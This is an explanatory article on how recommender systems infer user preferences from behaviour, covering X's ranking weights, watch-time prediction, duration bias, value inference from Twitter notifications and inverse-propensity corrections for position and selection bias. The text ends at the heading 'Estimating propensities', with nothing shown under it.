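# Recommender systems as learners of human preferences: inferring what users want from what they do

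## What recommender systems predict, and how their targets changed

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person, and in what order, from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Video sites, music services, online shops and social networks all depend on such systems. Facebook's system orders posts for more than 2 billion people. Meta, Facebook's owner, says it uses the system because most people have more posts waiting than they could get through in one sitting.

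To choose items for a person, a recommender system needs an estimate of what that person wants. People seldom say, so the system relies on a log of what they did. Engagement is any recorded action of a user on an item, such as a click, like, reply or share, and includes dwell time (how long the user lingered on the item) and watch time. Satisfaction is how good the person judges an item or session to have been, which the log does not record. Economists' older terms for this gap are revealed preference, which an observer infers from what a person does, and stated preference, which the person reports when asked. Somebody who scrolls through arguments for two hours and then calls the evening wasted has revealed one preference and stated another, and it is not obvious which one a recommender should serve. A company that ranks by engagement because it cannot measure satisfaction is using engagement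 as a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the thing that matters.

### From catalogue to feed

Running a large model over every item in the catalogue each time someone opens an app would take far too long, so most big systems work in stages, called a cascade. The feed of X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest one to follow because X publishes its code, and the description accompanying the 15 May 2026 release sets out the steps.

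The cascade starts with retrieval, which cuts the catalogue down to a manageable pool. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. One neural network turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and Phoenix fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, and posts that contain muted words or come from blocked authors.

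The system then ranks the remaining posts. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes in the user's history and estimates the probability that this user will like each post, reply to it, repost it, click on it, or follow its author. It also estimates the chance of unwelcome reactions: marking the post "not interested", muting or blocking the author, or filing a report. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of X's code as of August 2026, a few thousand candidates go in, 50 survive the scoring, and 35 reach the screen. The other 15 are spares, because a visibility check after the ranking removes some posts.

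At this point every post has a list of probabilities, and a feed needs a single order. The formula that turns the list into one number is the value function (some companies call it a value model). In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

score(user, post) = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P("not interested") + …

Each P is a machine-learned prediction about this user and this post, and each w is a weight that people at the company choose. Most of the judgement about what the feed is for goes into the weights, and there is no settled way to choose them. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a workshop with practitioners from seven large platforms. They report that finding the weights that keep users coming back is an unsolved statistical problem. Experiments give clean answers but have to be large and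 long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Past data is plentiful, but users who reply a lot differ from users who don't in ways that analysts can't fully adjust for.

### Two posts, three weights

Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reported the weights X published in August 2026, including 0.4 for a click, 5 for a reply and −43.2 for "not interested", X's version of a "see less" button. In the example below, post A is a recipe, post B is a jab at a politician, and the probabilities are invented.

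| | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(click) | 0.4 | 20% | 30% |
| P(reply) | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| P("not interested") | −43.2 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Score | | 0.080 + 0.050 − 0.086 = 0.044 | 0.120 + 0.150 − 0.216 = 0.054 |

Post B ranks first. The user is more than twice as likely to dismiss it, but also more likely to click on it and three times as likely to reply, so its total score is higher.

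If the last weight changes to −55.72 and everything else stays the same, Post A scores 0.130 − 0.111 = 0.019 and Post B scores 0.270 − 0.279 = −0.009, so Post A, the recipe, now ranks first. The order flips once the weight falls below about −46.7, even though users' behavior and the model's predictions are unchanged.

The example's weight of −55.72 is the one X was using in early December 2026, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code with an AI model's help. The example ignores the changes X's engineers made to other weights over the same months.

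Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. After the August release, many people saw the weights of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov relays X's clarification that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. An action that rare needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. Even with its large weight, the report term on an average post subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

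### Four things "the objective" can mean

Companies have objectives at several levels, so critics who say that platforms maximise engagement and companies that deny it can both be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels. The first is the company goal, typically daily active users or revenue. The second is a team's goal for the next six to twelve months, which the company measures against a holdout, a random group of users who do not get the team's new features. The third is the launch test, an experiment of a week or two that decides whether one change ships. The fourth is the set of weights in the value function.

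The targets at different levels need not agree. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement*, an essay for the Integrity Institute, that individual teams often have short-run engagement targets, while company leaders care most about retention, meaning whether and how often people come back. By this account, leaders would give up a lot of engagement for a small gain in retention. A feed can therefore rank by predicted replies even if the company doesn't value replies for their own sake. Replies are a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy for revenue on one view and for satisfaction on another.

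This generalisation comes from an insider, and the company experiments behind it are mostly unpublished, but it explains much about how the weights are set. Participants in the 2024 workshop reported that "active" engagement tends to predict retention better than passive engagement. For example, a long comment tends to predict it better than a short one, and a bookmark or follow better than a glance.

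### From stars to hours

Recommender research began by predicting stated preferences. In 1994 Paul Resnick and colleagues described GroupLens, a system for the Usenet discussion boards. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and the software used the scores of people who had agreed with a reader before to predict the score that reader would give an unread article. Engineers call this approach collaborative filtering.

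The Netflix Prize was the high point of that programme. In October 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD-by-mail business, released about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 customers. It offered a million dollars to the first team whose predictions had an error 10% below that of its own system, Cinematch. The measure was root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch's error on the test data was 0.9525 stars. In 2009 a coalition of teams, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, reached 0.8567 and won the prize.

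Netflix never put the system that won the Netflix Prize into service. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work, and that the business had meanwhile moved from DVDs to streaming. Ratings were also a flawed target. Few people rate films, and those who do choose which ones to rate, so the ratings are weak evidence about other people and unrated films. The error measure also gives accuracy on a film the customer would never consider the same weight as accuracy on the film at the top of their list. A streaming service needs to predict what customers will watch next, and it has a complete log of what they have already watched.

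The difficulty with such a log is that it holds no dislikes. A person who has not watched a programme may hate it or may never have heard of it. In 2008 Yifan Hu, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky proposed a way round this in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, using television viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes. They split each observation in two. Let r be how much of a programme a household watched, so that 0.7 means 70% of it and 2 means all of it twice. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is c = 1 + αr, where α is a constant that they set to about 40. The model then learns a vector x for each user and y for each programme so as to minimise

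Σ c × (p − x·y)²

over all pairs of user and programme, plus a penalty that keeps the vectors small. A household that never watched a programme counts as a weak "no", with confidence 1. One that watched it ten times over counts as a "yes" with confidence 401. So behaviour enters as evidence of varying strength, and the absence of behaviour is evidence too, of the weakest sort.

The method made it practical to infer preferences from behavior at scale. Hu, Koren and Volinsky acknowledged that it could not detect when a purchase was a gift or when a viewer was asleep in front of the television.

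### YouTube gives up on clicks

By the end of the 2000s, clicks were the obvious behaviour to predict online because every item produced plenty of them. YouTube optimised its search results and suggested videos for views, which in practice meant clicks. Its 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explained that this rewarded videos that attracted clicks, even if people then abandoned them, and gave thumbnails showing cleavage as an example. Viewers click before they have seen the video, so clicks measure how appealing the thumbnail and title are.

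YouTube made watch time the new target for its suggested videos in March 2012, and a later post, *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched*, announced the same change for search. The system was meant to favour videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched next. YouTube justified this with an explicit inference from revealed preference, that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. It added that more watching also meant more revenue for creators.

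After YouTube began optimising for watch time, it reported less clicking and more watching. The increase in watching is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because a system that optimises watch time should produce more of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite better evidence from a later YouTube account, in which clicks fell in the short term but retention rose over the long term. This result also comes from YouTube, but the ranking did not directly optimise retention, so retention is at least a partly independent check. Watch time also caused problems, first because long videos collect more minutes than short ones whatever their merits.

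### Facebook puts points on conversation

Facebook's complaint about its feed was that people were reading and watching but talking to each other less. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" and warned that time spent on the site would probably fall. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal later published the internal points scheme. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how close the two people were.

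Facebook's five-point weight for reactions was slightly older. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported from leaked documents that the company had weighted "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" five times as heavily as the like to push more emotional content. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so shows a stronger impression. The confidence term in the 2008 television paper used the same idea, with repetition in place of effort. But choosing an angry face also takes an extra step, so the weight treated strong feeling as approval. One employee warned of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

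The amount of damage the "angry" reaction did is debatable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" some 25 to 30 times as often, so "love" had far more total influence on the feed. This argument is fair for the average post but weaker for posts that drew mostly anger. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero, and engagement did not suffer, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's summary of the reporting. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 the company went further for political posts, removing all the ranking weight they gained from predicted comments and shares.

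That last revision is hard to reconcile with a single list of fixed weights per action, because what an action indicates about a user's preferences depends on the item. Comments and shares are the kind of active engagement that the workshop participants thought most valuable, and on a friend's wedding photographs they may well be. Under a post about an election, the same actions can be part of an argument.

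### Adding a term for satisfaction

Engagement is a flawed target however it is weighted, because people engage with things they say they would rather not see. Zuckerberg said in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". YouTube had a similar problem with tabloid-style videos. When it demoted them, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

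Platforms responded by asking users directly. YouTube and Facebook both survey a sample of users about particular items, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and use the predictions in ranking. Facebook asks whether a post was "worth your time". Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys of this kind. The value function treats the predicted answer as another probability with its own weight, alongside those for clicks and replies, so somebody still has to decide how much a worthwhile post should count relative to a reply.

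### Large feeds in 2026

The best-documented feeds still use a weighted sum of predictions. Meta says that Facebook's main feed uses over 100 prediction models, whose influence varies by person and by post. For example, Meta considers a like a strong sign of interest from people who use the button, and reading time a better sign from those who don't. For short videos, Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a light model that selects roughly 10 to 100 candidates. Heavier models then predict, among other things, how long the user will watch and whether they will finish, go on to another reel, hide the reel, or ask for less of the same. Meta lists these predictions without their weights.

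X has gone furthest in publishing its weights. Its first release of 2026, in January, omitted them, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers were unimpressed. X published the weights on 13 August. Besides the weights above, a repost counted 1, a follow 4, a post sent by private message 5 and a copied link 20. Each predicted second of dwell time added 0.004, so about two minutes of reading counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* quoted a reading of the code from 2023 in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. By August 2026 a reply was worth five, although X had also introduced a bonus that raised the reply weight to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other.

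*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that X makes to the order of posts after computing the sum. X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. X also spreads similar posts apart.

X also keeps changing the weights. According to Mick's thread, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, in four steps. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order unchanged. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the "not interested" penalty fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. Relative to clicks, whose weight fell to 0.274, the penalty grew considerably.

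A newer design, the generative recommender, aims to eliminate the cascade. Each item has a short code made of a few symbols, called a "semantic ID", and similar items have similar codes. A model trained on people's histories writes the code of the next item symbol by symbol, much as a language model writes the next word. OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, pioneered showing the first few outputs directly to the user. Companies use the word "generative" loosely. *TGR* (2026), which describes Tencent's system, distinguishes a model that borrows the architecture but still gives every item a score, and so is a new ranker in the old pipeline, from one meant to replace retrieval, ranking and reranking together.

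*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina and Ulianova, 2026) reports a live test at Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a preliminary ranker and a final ranker. Lipkina and Ulianova write that training the model only to predict the next item was not enough, because this misses the finer preferences contained in the production ranking objectives. So they trained a large "teacher" ranker that never serves users, and trained the smaller live model to reproduce the teacher's scores.

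Elsewhere the evidence for dropping the cascade is mixed. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) finds that generative models still commonly serve as the retrieval stage, supplying hundreds of candidates to a separate ranker. Reinforcement learning, which is further training on rewards, improves the top of such a model's list but causes good items lower down to drop out. This helps a system that shows its first few outputs and harms one that passes on a long list. Even the best-performing variant of OneRec generates candidates for a separate reward model to choose from. *UniPinRec* (2026), from Pinterest, cites recent work in which semantic IDs did not clearly improve on older retrieval methods, partly because the short codes lose information and partly because new items fare badly.

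Designers still have to choose a target when they rebuild a recommender as an end-to-end model. In advertising, Sun, Liu and Zhang (2026) describe the mismatch between what interests the user and what earns money as a central difficulty of end-to-end models, and in *OneRanker* they add a component to the model to account for revenue. In a cascade like X's, an outsider can see such a trade-off in a list of weights and tell when it changes. In an end-to-end model, the trade-off is set by the teacher's scores or the reward, and training spreads it across the parameters, so publishing the code would not reveal it.

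## What clicks, dwell time and watch time reveal about satisfaction

Companies learn what people want from the same kind of behaviour logs whether they rank with a published list of weights or with one end-to-end model. Some actions in those logs are much better evidence of satisfaction than others.

### Clicks

A click mostly reflects an item's title and thumbnail, as YouTube found, and partly its position on the page. Search engine researchers ran into this problem early. In *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005), Fox, Karnawat and colleagues found that searchers' behaviour correlates with their own ratings of satisfaction. They wanted an alternative to asking for ratings, which is expensive and changes how people search. The field settled on a rule of thumb that a click counts as a "satisfied click" only if the searcher stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. Someone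 who returns to the results after five seconds probably did not find what they wanted.

*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (2014), from Microsoft, objected that a single dwell-time threshold assumes every page needs the same time to satisfy a reader. Ten seconds is plenty for looking up a train time, but a reader may spend thirty seconds on a long article before finding that it is the wrong one.

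A missing click is ambiguous too. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) studied "good abandonment", in which a searcher clicks nothing because the results page already contains the answer. A system that learns only from clicks would record that search as a failure.

### Likes, replies and skips

A like seems to be better evidence than a click because it is deliberate, but likes are scarce, and it is often unclear what the person liked. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a like on a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys could be for the awards, the artist or the dress. Replies are even harder to interpret, because people also reply to posts that make them angry.

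Full-screen feeds such as TikTok's record many skips. They play the next video without waiting for a click, so every video shown produces a watch time, which is close to zero if the person quickly swipes away. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, found that most people shown a 30-second video on Kuaishou or WeChat either skipped it or finished it. A skip is still weak evidence of dislike, because the viewer may have been in a hurry or may have seen the video before. Watch time also cannot go below zero, so mild indifference and strong dislike can produce the same record.

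Watch time became the standard proxy for interest in short video because clicks and ratings are often missing and likes, comments and shares are sparse, according to *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok's owner ByteDance. But as Trattner (2026) points out in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, a person may finish a video out of enjoyment or fear, or to check whether it is true, and watch time does not reliably show which. YouTube has known about this problem for years. In 2019 Fortune reported that the company was looking for a measure of "quality watch time" and had not settled how it would work. More recently Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, told an interviewer that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value", according to PPC Land, a trade publication.

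### Predicting minutes with a yes-or-no model

To rank by watch time, a system needs the expected watch time per impression (one showing of an item to one person), counting impressions without a click as zero. This is awkward to predict directly because nearly all the data points are zero and a few are very large.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a workaround that became an industry standard. It uses logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no questions, to estimate the probability p that an impression leads to a watch. During training, an impression that nobody clicked counts once, while one that led to a watch counts in proportion to the minutes watched.

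Take N impressions that look alike to the model, of which k led to watches lasting T₁, T₂, … T_k minutes. Training picks the p that minimises

−(T₁ + … + T_k) × ln p − (N − k) × ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds, p/(1 − p):

odds = (T₁ + … + T_k) / (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom by N turns the numerator into the expected watch time per impression, E(T), and the denominator into one minus the click rate:

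odds = E(T) / (1 − k/N)

When the click rate is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the odds are close to the expected watch time. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 20 people watch it for an average of 5 minutes. The total is 100 minutes, so the odds are 100/980, or 0.102. The true expected watch time is 100/1,000, or 0.1 minutes per impression, so the model's estimate is 2% too high. These odds correspond to a p of about 9%, although only 2% of people clicked, so p is no longer the probability of a click. The system uses only the odds.

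The approximation fails in a full-screen feed, which has no clicks. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method for Kuaishou by counting a view as a "yes" if it lasted longer than 60% of all views. About 40% of views then count as "yes", compared with a click rate of around 1% in YouTube's setting, so the denominator matters a great deal.

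Suppose 40% of the views of one video pass the threshold and last 60 seconds on average, while 70% of the views of another pass it and last 30 seconds. Ignoring the few seconds from the other views, the first video averages 24 seconds per view and the second 21. But the odds are 24/0.6 = 40 for the first and 21/0.3 = 70 for the second, so ranking by the odds wrongly puts the second video on top. Zhan and colleagues correct for this by also learning to predict the chance that a view passes the threshold, then multiplying the odds by one minus that chance.

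Other engineers have gone back to predicting minutes directly. Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025), in *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System*, did this at the streaming service Tubi with a formula that insurers use for claims. Most policyholders claim nothing in a given year and the rest claim widely varying amounts, and watch times on Tubi follow a similar pattern. Zheng and colleagues report that the change raised viewing time and revenue in a live test. They say Tubi wants more viewing time because it makes room for more advertisements.

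### Long videos earn more minutes

Predicting watch time more accurately does not remove its tilt towards long videos, which researchers call duration bias. Zhan and colleagues documented this bias in more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou, and found that the app's recommendations had shifted steadily towards longer videos over 11 months. The shift reinforces itself because showing long videos more often gives the next model more data about them, and the weighted regression gives those examples extra weight.

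The usual remedy is to compare each view only with views of videos of similar length. Zhan and colleagues sort the training data into groups by video length, with the same number of views in each. Within each group, they convert each watch time to a quantile, the fraction of the group's watch times that are no longer than it. A single model then learns to predict these quantiles for all the groups.

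The table shows, with invented figures, what this does to two videos competing for one viewer.

| | Bicycle repair clip, 30 seconds | History lecture, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted watch time | 24 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Share of the video watched | 80% | 10% |
| Quantile among videos of similar length | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Ranking by seconds puts the lecture first, but ranking by quantile puts the clip first, because 24 seconds is a good result for a 30-second video and one minute is a poor result for a ten-minute lecture. Ranking by the share watched also puts the clip first, but it corrects for length more crudely, since few people finish anything that lasts ten minutes. If the model predicted that this viewer would watch four minutes of the lecture, and that was at the 0.85 quantile for videos of its length, ranking by quantile would put the lecture first. Ranking by share would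 still put it second, because four minutes is only 40% of the lecture, compared with 80% of the clip.

Zhan and colleagues' system, however, converts each predicted quantile back into seconds and ranks videos by those, so the lecture in the table would return to first place. They wanted to stop long videos from dominating the training, but they regard the extra time people spend on long videos as a real effect worth keeping. In a one-day live test, with 5% of Kuaishou's users in each arm, total watch time was 0.746% higher than with a model that predicted seconds directly. A typical improvement at the company is about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change measurably. The test is good evidence that the method predicts watch time better, but it has little bearing on whether people were more satisfied.

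Converting quantiles back into seconds also introduces error. Suppose that in one group of videos the median view lasts 10 seconds and a view at the 95th percentile lasts 300. If a viewer's watch time is equally likely to be at the 5th or the 95th percentile, the average quantile is 0.5, which converts to 10 seconds, but the viewer's average watch time is about 150 seconds. Researchers were still working on such problems in 2026. *PIT-SUN* (2026) proposes a conversion designed to stay consistent with the expected value, and *DADF* (2026) corrects watch-time predictions using the shape of the whole distribution.

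### Finished videos and habitual skippers

A video's length also limits what finishing it can show. Quantiles and completion rates give every finished video about the same top mark, but Zhao and colleagues found that people who finished longer videos were more likely to like or forward them than people who finished short ones. Part of this may be because a longer video leaves more time to press a button. Even so, two people who both finish a 30-second video have the same record, even if one would happily have watched another two minutes.

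Zhao and colleagues therefore try to estimate counterfactual watch time, the time a person would have spent if the video had been long enough. If the person stopped early, it equals the recorded time. If the person finished, the recorded time is only a lower limit, and the model has to infer the rest. They then use an economic model to relate this time to interest. In this model, each further second of a video brings the viewer a little less enjoyment but takes the same time and attention, and the viewer stops when the enjoyment no longer outweighs the time and attention. A longer counterfactual watch time therefore implies greater interest at the start.

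This assumes that people stop watching when it is no longer worth it to them. In this model, someone who keeps watching against their better judgement looks like someone with a strong interest, and watch time is most misleading in these cases.

Viewers' habits also differ, and twenty seconds is a long time for someone who swipes past almost everything. Liu and colleagues compare each watch time with other people's watch times on the same video, and with the same person's watch times on other videos of roughly similar length. They express each comparison as a quantile and combine the two into one score, which they use directly to rank videos. In a live test, the combined score raised watch time by 0.32%, cut the skip rate by 0.86% and raised the number of days people used the app by 0.03%.

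Comparing a person with other viewers of the same video removes the effect of the video's general quality along with that of its length, a flaw that Liu and colleagues do not discuss. By construction, every video's average quantile among its own viewers is one half, so a superb video that nearly everyone finishes gets the same average as a dull one that nearly everyone drops. Comparing with a person's own history avoids this flaw, because a superb video will stand out in most people's histories. In the live test, the version that used only the person's history raised watch time by 0.25%, against 0.06% for the version that used only the video's other viewers. This result fits the argument, though watch time alone cannot show which version comes closer to what people value.

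Researchers have also tried to remove noise, meaning watch time that does not come from interest. Liu and colleagues describe D2Co, a method that fits a mixture of bell curves to watch times to estimate this noise and the bias from video length together. Another approach estimates the full range of likely watch times for each pairing of a person and a video. But people rarely watch the same video twice, so the model usually has only one observation from which to learn each range.

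### Value as a hidden cause

Each of these methods corrects one signal at a time. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use all the signals together. They represent whether a person valued an item, which the logs don't record, as a variable V that is either 1 or 0. They then try to estimate the probability that V is 1 given everything the person did with the item. A platform could then train its recommender to predict that probability instead of a sum of clicks and replies with hand-picked weights.

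Since nobody observes V, the method needs an anchor, one behaviour whose meaning the designer assumes in advance. Milli and colleagues worked with Twitter's recommended notifications and used the "see less often" button as their anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They rejected likes because people also liked tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose people value half of their notifications and press "see less often" on 1% of all notifications, always ones they don't value. They then press it on 2% of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on only 0.1% of the notifications whose tweet they also retweeted, then about 5% of those were unvalued, because 5% of 2% is 0.1%. So when someone retweets, there is about a 95% chance that they valued the notification.

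When Milli and colleagues tried this simple version on three days of data from millions of users, it gave impossible answers, with negative probabilities for most behaviours. They traced a large part of the trouble to the order in which people act. People often open a notification to find out what it is and only then ask for fewer like it, so opening looked like a sign of dislike. Their full model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, and it includes arrows from clicking and opening to the "see less often" button. Those arrows made a large difference to the estimated probability that a person valued a notification:

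| What the person did | Without those arrows | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Stayed on the tweet over 6 seconds | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Clicked a link in it | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liked | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stayed on the tweet over 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The assumed starting probability of value was 0.5, so without the arrows most behaviours counted as evidence against value. The full model also accounts for combinations of behaviours. Spending a long time in the app after opening a notification from the phone's home screen raises the probability to 0.91. A long stay after a click inside the app gives only 0.64, which makes sense because the person was already using the app.

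The method assumes that people press the anchor button at different rates for items they value and items they do not, whatever else they have done. It also assumes that nothing else in the log results from the press, and that a press is equally strong evidence whether or not the person opened the notification first.

Milli and colleagues also needed to know how often people click on things they value, so they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that people valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. On that assumption, the more clicks the chosen notifications drew compared with the random ones, the more strongly a click counts as a sign of value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weakness, because Twitter had trained the algorithm to get clicks, so its choices would draw more of them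 for other reasons too.

The 0.93 for replies may also be misleading. The model treats someone who replies in fury but never asks for less of the same as having valued the tweet. "Value" here means roughly "did not lead to a request for less", and a different anchor would change that meaning.

Milli and colleagues checked that the probabilities came out in a sensible order, and suggested comparing them with users' survey answers as a further test. They did not judge the result by engagement, since it was meant to measure something else. They also argue that if a platform records only clicks, no model of this kind can recover what people value, so platforms need to give users better ways to respond.

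## Correcting for position and for what users were never shown

Click counts can mislead a recommender system even when the clicks reflect real interest, because the counts also depend on which items people had a chance to click. Position bias is the tendency to notice, and therefore click, items near the top of a list more than items further down. Exposure bias arises because the log holds reactions only to items the system chose to show, so an item that nobody saw can look the same as an item that nobody wanted. Users introduce selection bias when they decide what to rate. In the Netflix Prize ratings, for example, people mostly watched and rated films they expected to like.

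The standard correction uses the propensity, which is the probability that a person saw or noticed an item (or, for ratings, that they rated it). It gives more weight to logged observations with a low propensity.

### The examination model

The simplest model of position bias splits a click into two steps. The person notices the item, which depends only on its position, and then clicks if the item is relevant to them:

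P(click) = P(noticing the position) × P(item is relevant)

"Relevant" means only that the person would click on the item if they noticed it. Suppose a system always shows item A first, where everybody notices it, and item B fifth, where people notice it 20% of the time.

| | Item A, first place | Item B, fifth place |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Raw click rate | 10% | 4% |
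| Chance of noticing | 100% | 20% |
| People who noticed | 1,000 | about 200 |
| Corrected click rate | 10% | 20% |

Inverse-propensity weighting gives the corrected rate by counting each click as 1/p clicks, where p is the chance that a user notices that position. B's 40 clicks count as 40/0.2 = 200, so B is twice as appealing as A to users who notice it.

To see why the method is unbiased, take one person and one item. Let r be 1 if the person would click on noticing the item, and 0 if not. With probability p the person notices it, and the system records r/p. Otherwise the system records 0. The average is

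p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r

The p cancels, so the average does not depend on position, provided that p is correct and above zero. An unclicked item contributes zero whether the person disliked it or missed it, so the method does not require knowing which.

The idea comes from survey sampling. Horvitz and Thompson set it out in 1952, and pollsters use a version of it to correct for people who don't answer.

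### Evidence that the correction works

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, applied the weights to search. Their method trains a ranker to put clicked results as high as possible, weighting each click by 1/p. They first simulated clicks on a Yahoo collection of search results that human judges had rated. In the simulation, the chance of noticing a result was proportional to one over its rank. As the number of clicks grew, the corrected ranker approached the quality of one trained on the judges' ratings. The uncorrected ranker hardly improved, because more clicks reduce random error but not the bias.

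About a third of the simulated clicks landed on irrelevant results, which did less harm than one might expect. If people mistakenly click on irrelevant results at the same rate in every position, the mistakes add the same amount to every item, and that amount cancels out when the system compares two orderings of one list. The best ranker still scores highest, as long as people click on relevant results more often than irrelevant ones.

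Joachims and colleagues then trained a ranker, corrected for position, on 21 days of clicks from a live search engine for scientific articles. To compare two rankers, they merged both sets of results for each query into one list and counted which ranker's results drew more clicks. The corrected ranker beat the engine's hand-tuned one on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without correction, it won 95 and lost 60, with 102 ties. This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from a few hundred queries on one specialist site, and clicks were again the measure of success.

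*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) tests a correction for selection bias in ratings. The researchers took 100,000 film ratings, used a model to fill in the missing ones, and treated the completed set as the "true" ratings. They then hid 95% of them, mostly low ones, to imitate how people rate. They compared a predictor that gave five stars to some films that deserved one with another that gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four. The first was worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. On the visible ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the first predictor looked better, because most of the one-star ratings it got wrong were hidden. Inverse-propensity weighting recovered both true errors.

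To test their method on real ratings, Schnabel and colleagues needed people to rate items picked at random. Few companies ask for such ratings, but Yahoo had done so for songs. The researchers trained on some 300,000 ratings that Yahoo users had volunteered and tested on the random ones. Weighting the volunteered ratings to correct for which songs people chose to rate cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989, so a typical error fell from about 1.4 stars to 1.0. In a simulated coat shop with 290 paid participants, the error fell much less, from 1.202 to 1.093. The Yahoo result also depended on a little unbiased data, because the weights were estimated partly from 5% of the random ratings.

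### Judging a new system from an old system's logs

Schnabel and colleagues compare a recommendation to a medical treatment. Medical records show how patients fared on the drug they took, but not how they would have fared on another. Similarly, a company with a new recommender has only users' responses to the old one. Estimating the new system's performance from the old system's log is called off-policy evaluation, where a "policy" is a rule for choosing items.

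The estimate weights each logged outcome by how much more often the new system would have made the same choice:

value of new system = average of (P_new / P_old) × outcome

Suppose the old system showed item A to a random 90% of 1,000 visitors and item B to the other 10%. A got 90 clicks from 900 people, and B got 20 from 100. The new system would show each item half the time. To estimate its click rate before launching it, engineers weight each click by the new probability of showing the item divided by the old one. A click on A counts as 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a click on B as 0.5/0.1, or 5. The total is 50 + 100 = 150 clicks per 1,000 visitors, so the company can expect a click rate of 15%, up from 11%. Engineers also use this ratio to train recommenders by reinforcement learning.

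This works only if the old system chose partly at random what to show and the company recorded the probabilities it used. If the old system had shown A to everyone, its log would contain no data on how users respond to B.

### Estimating propensities

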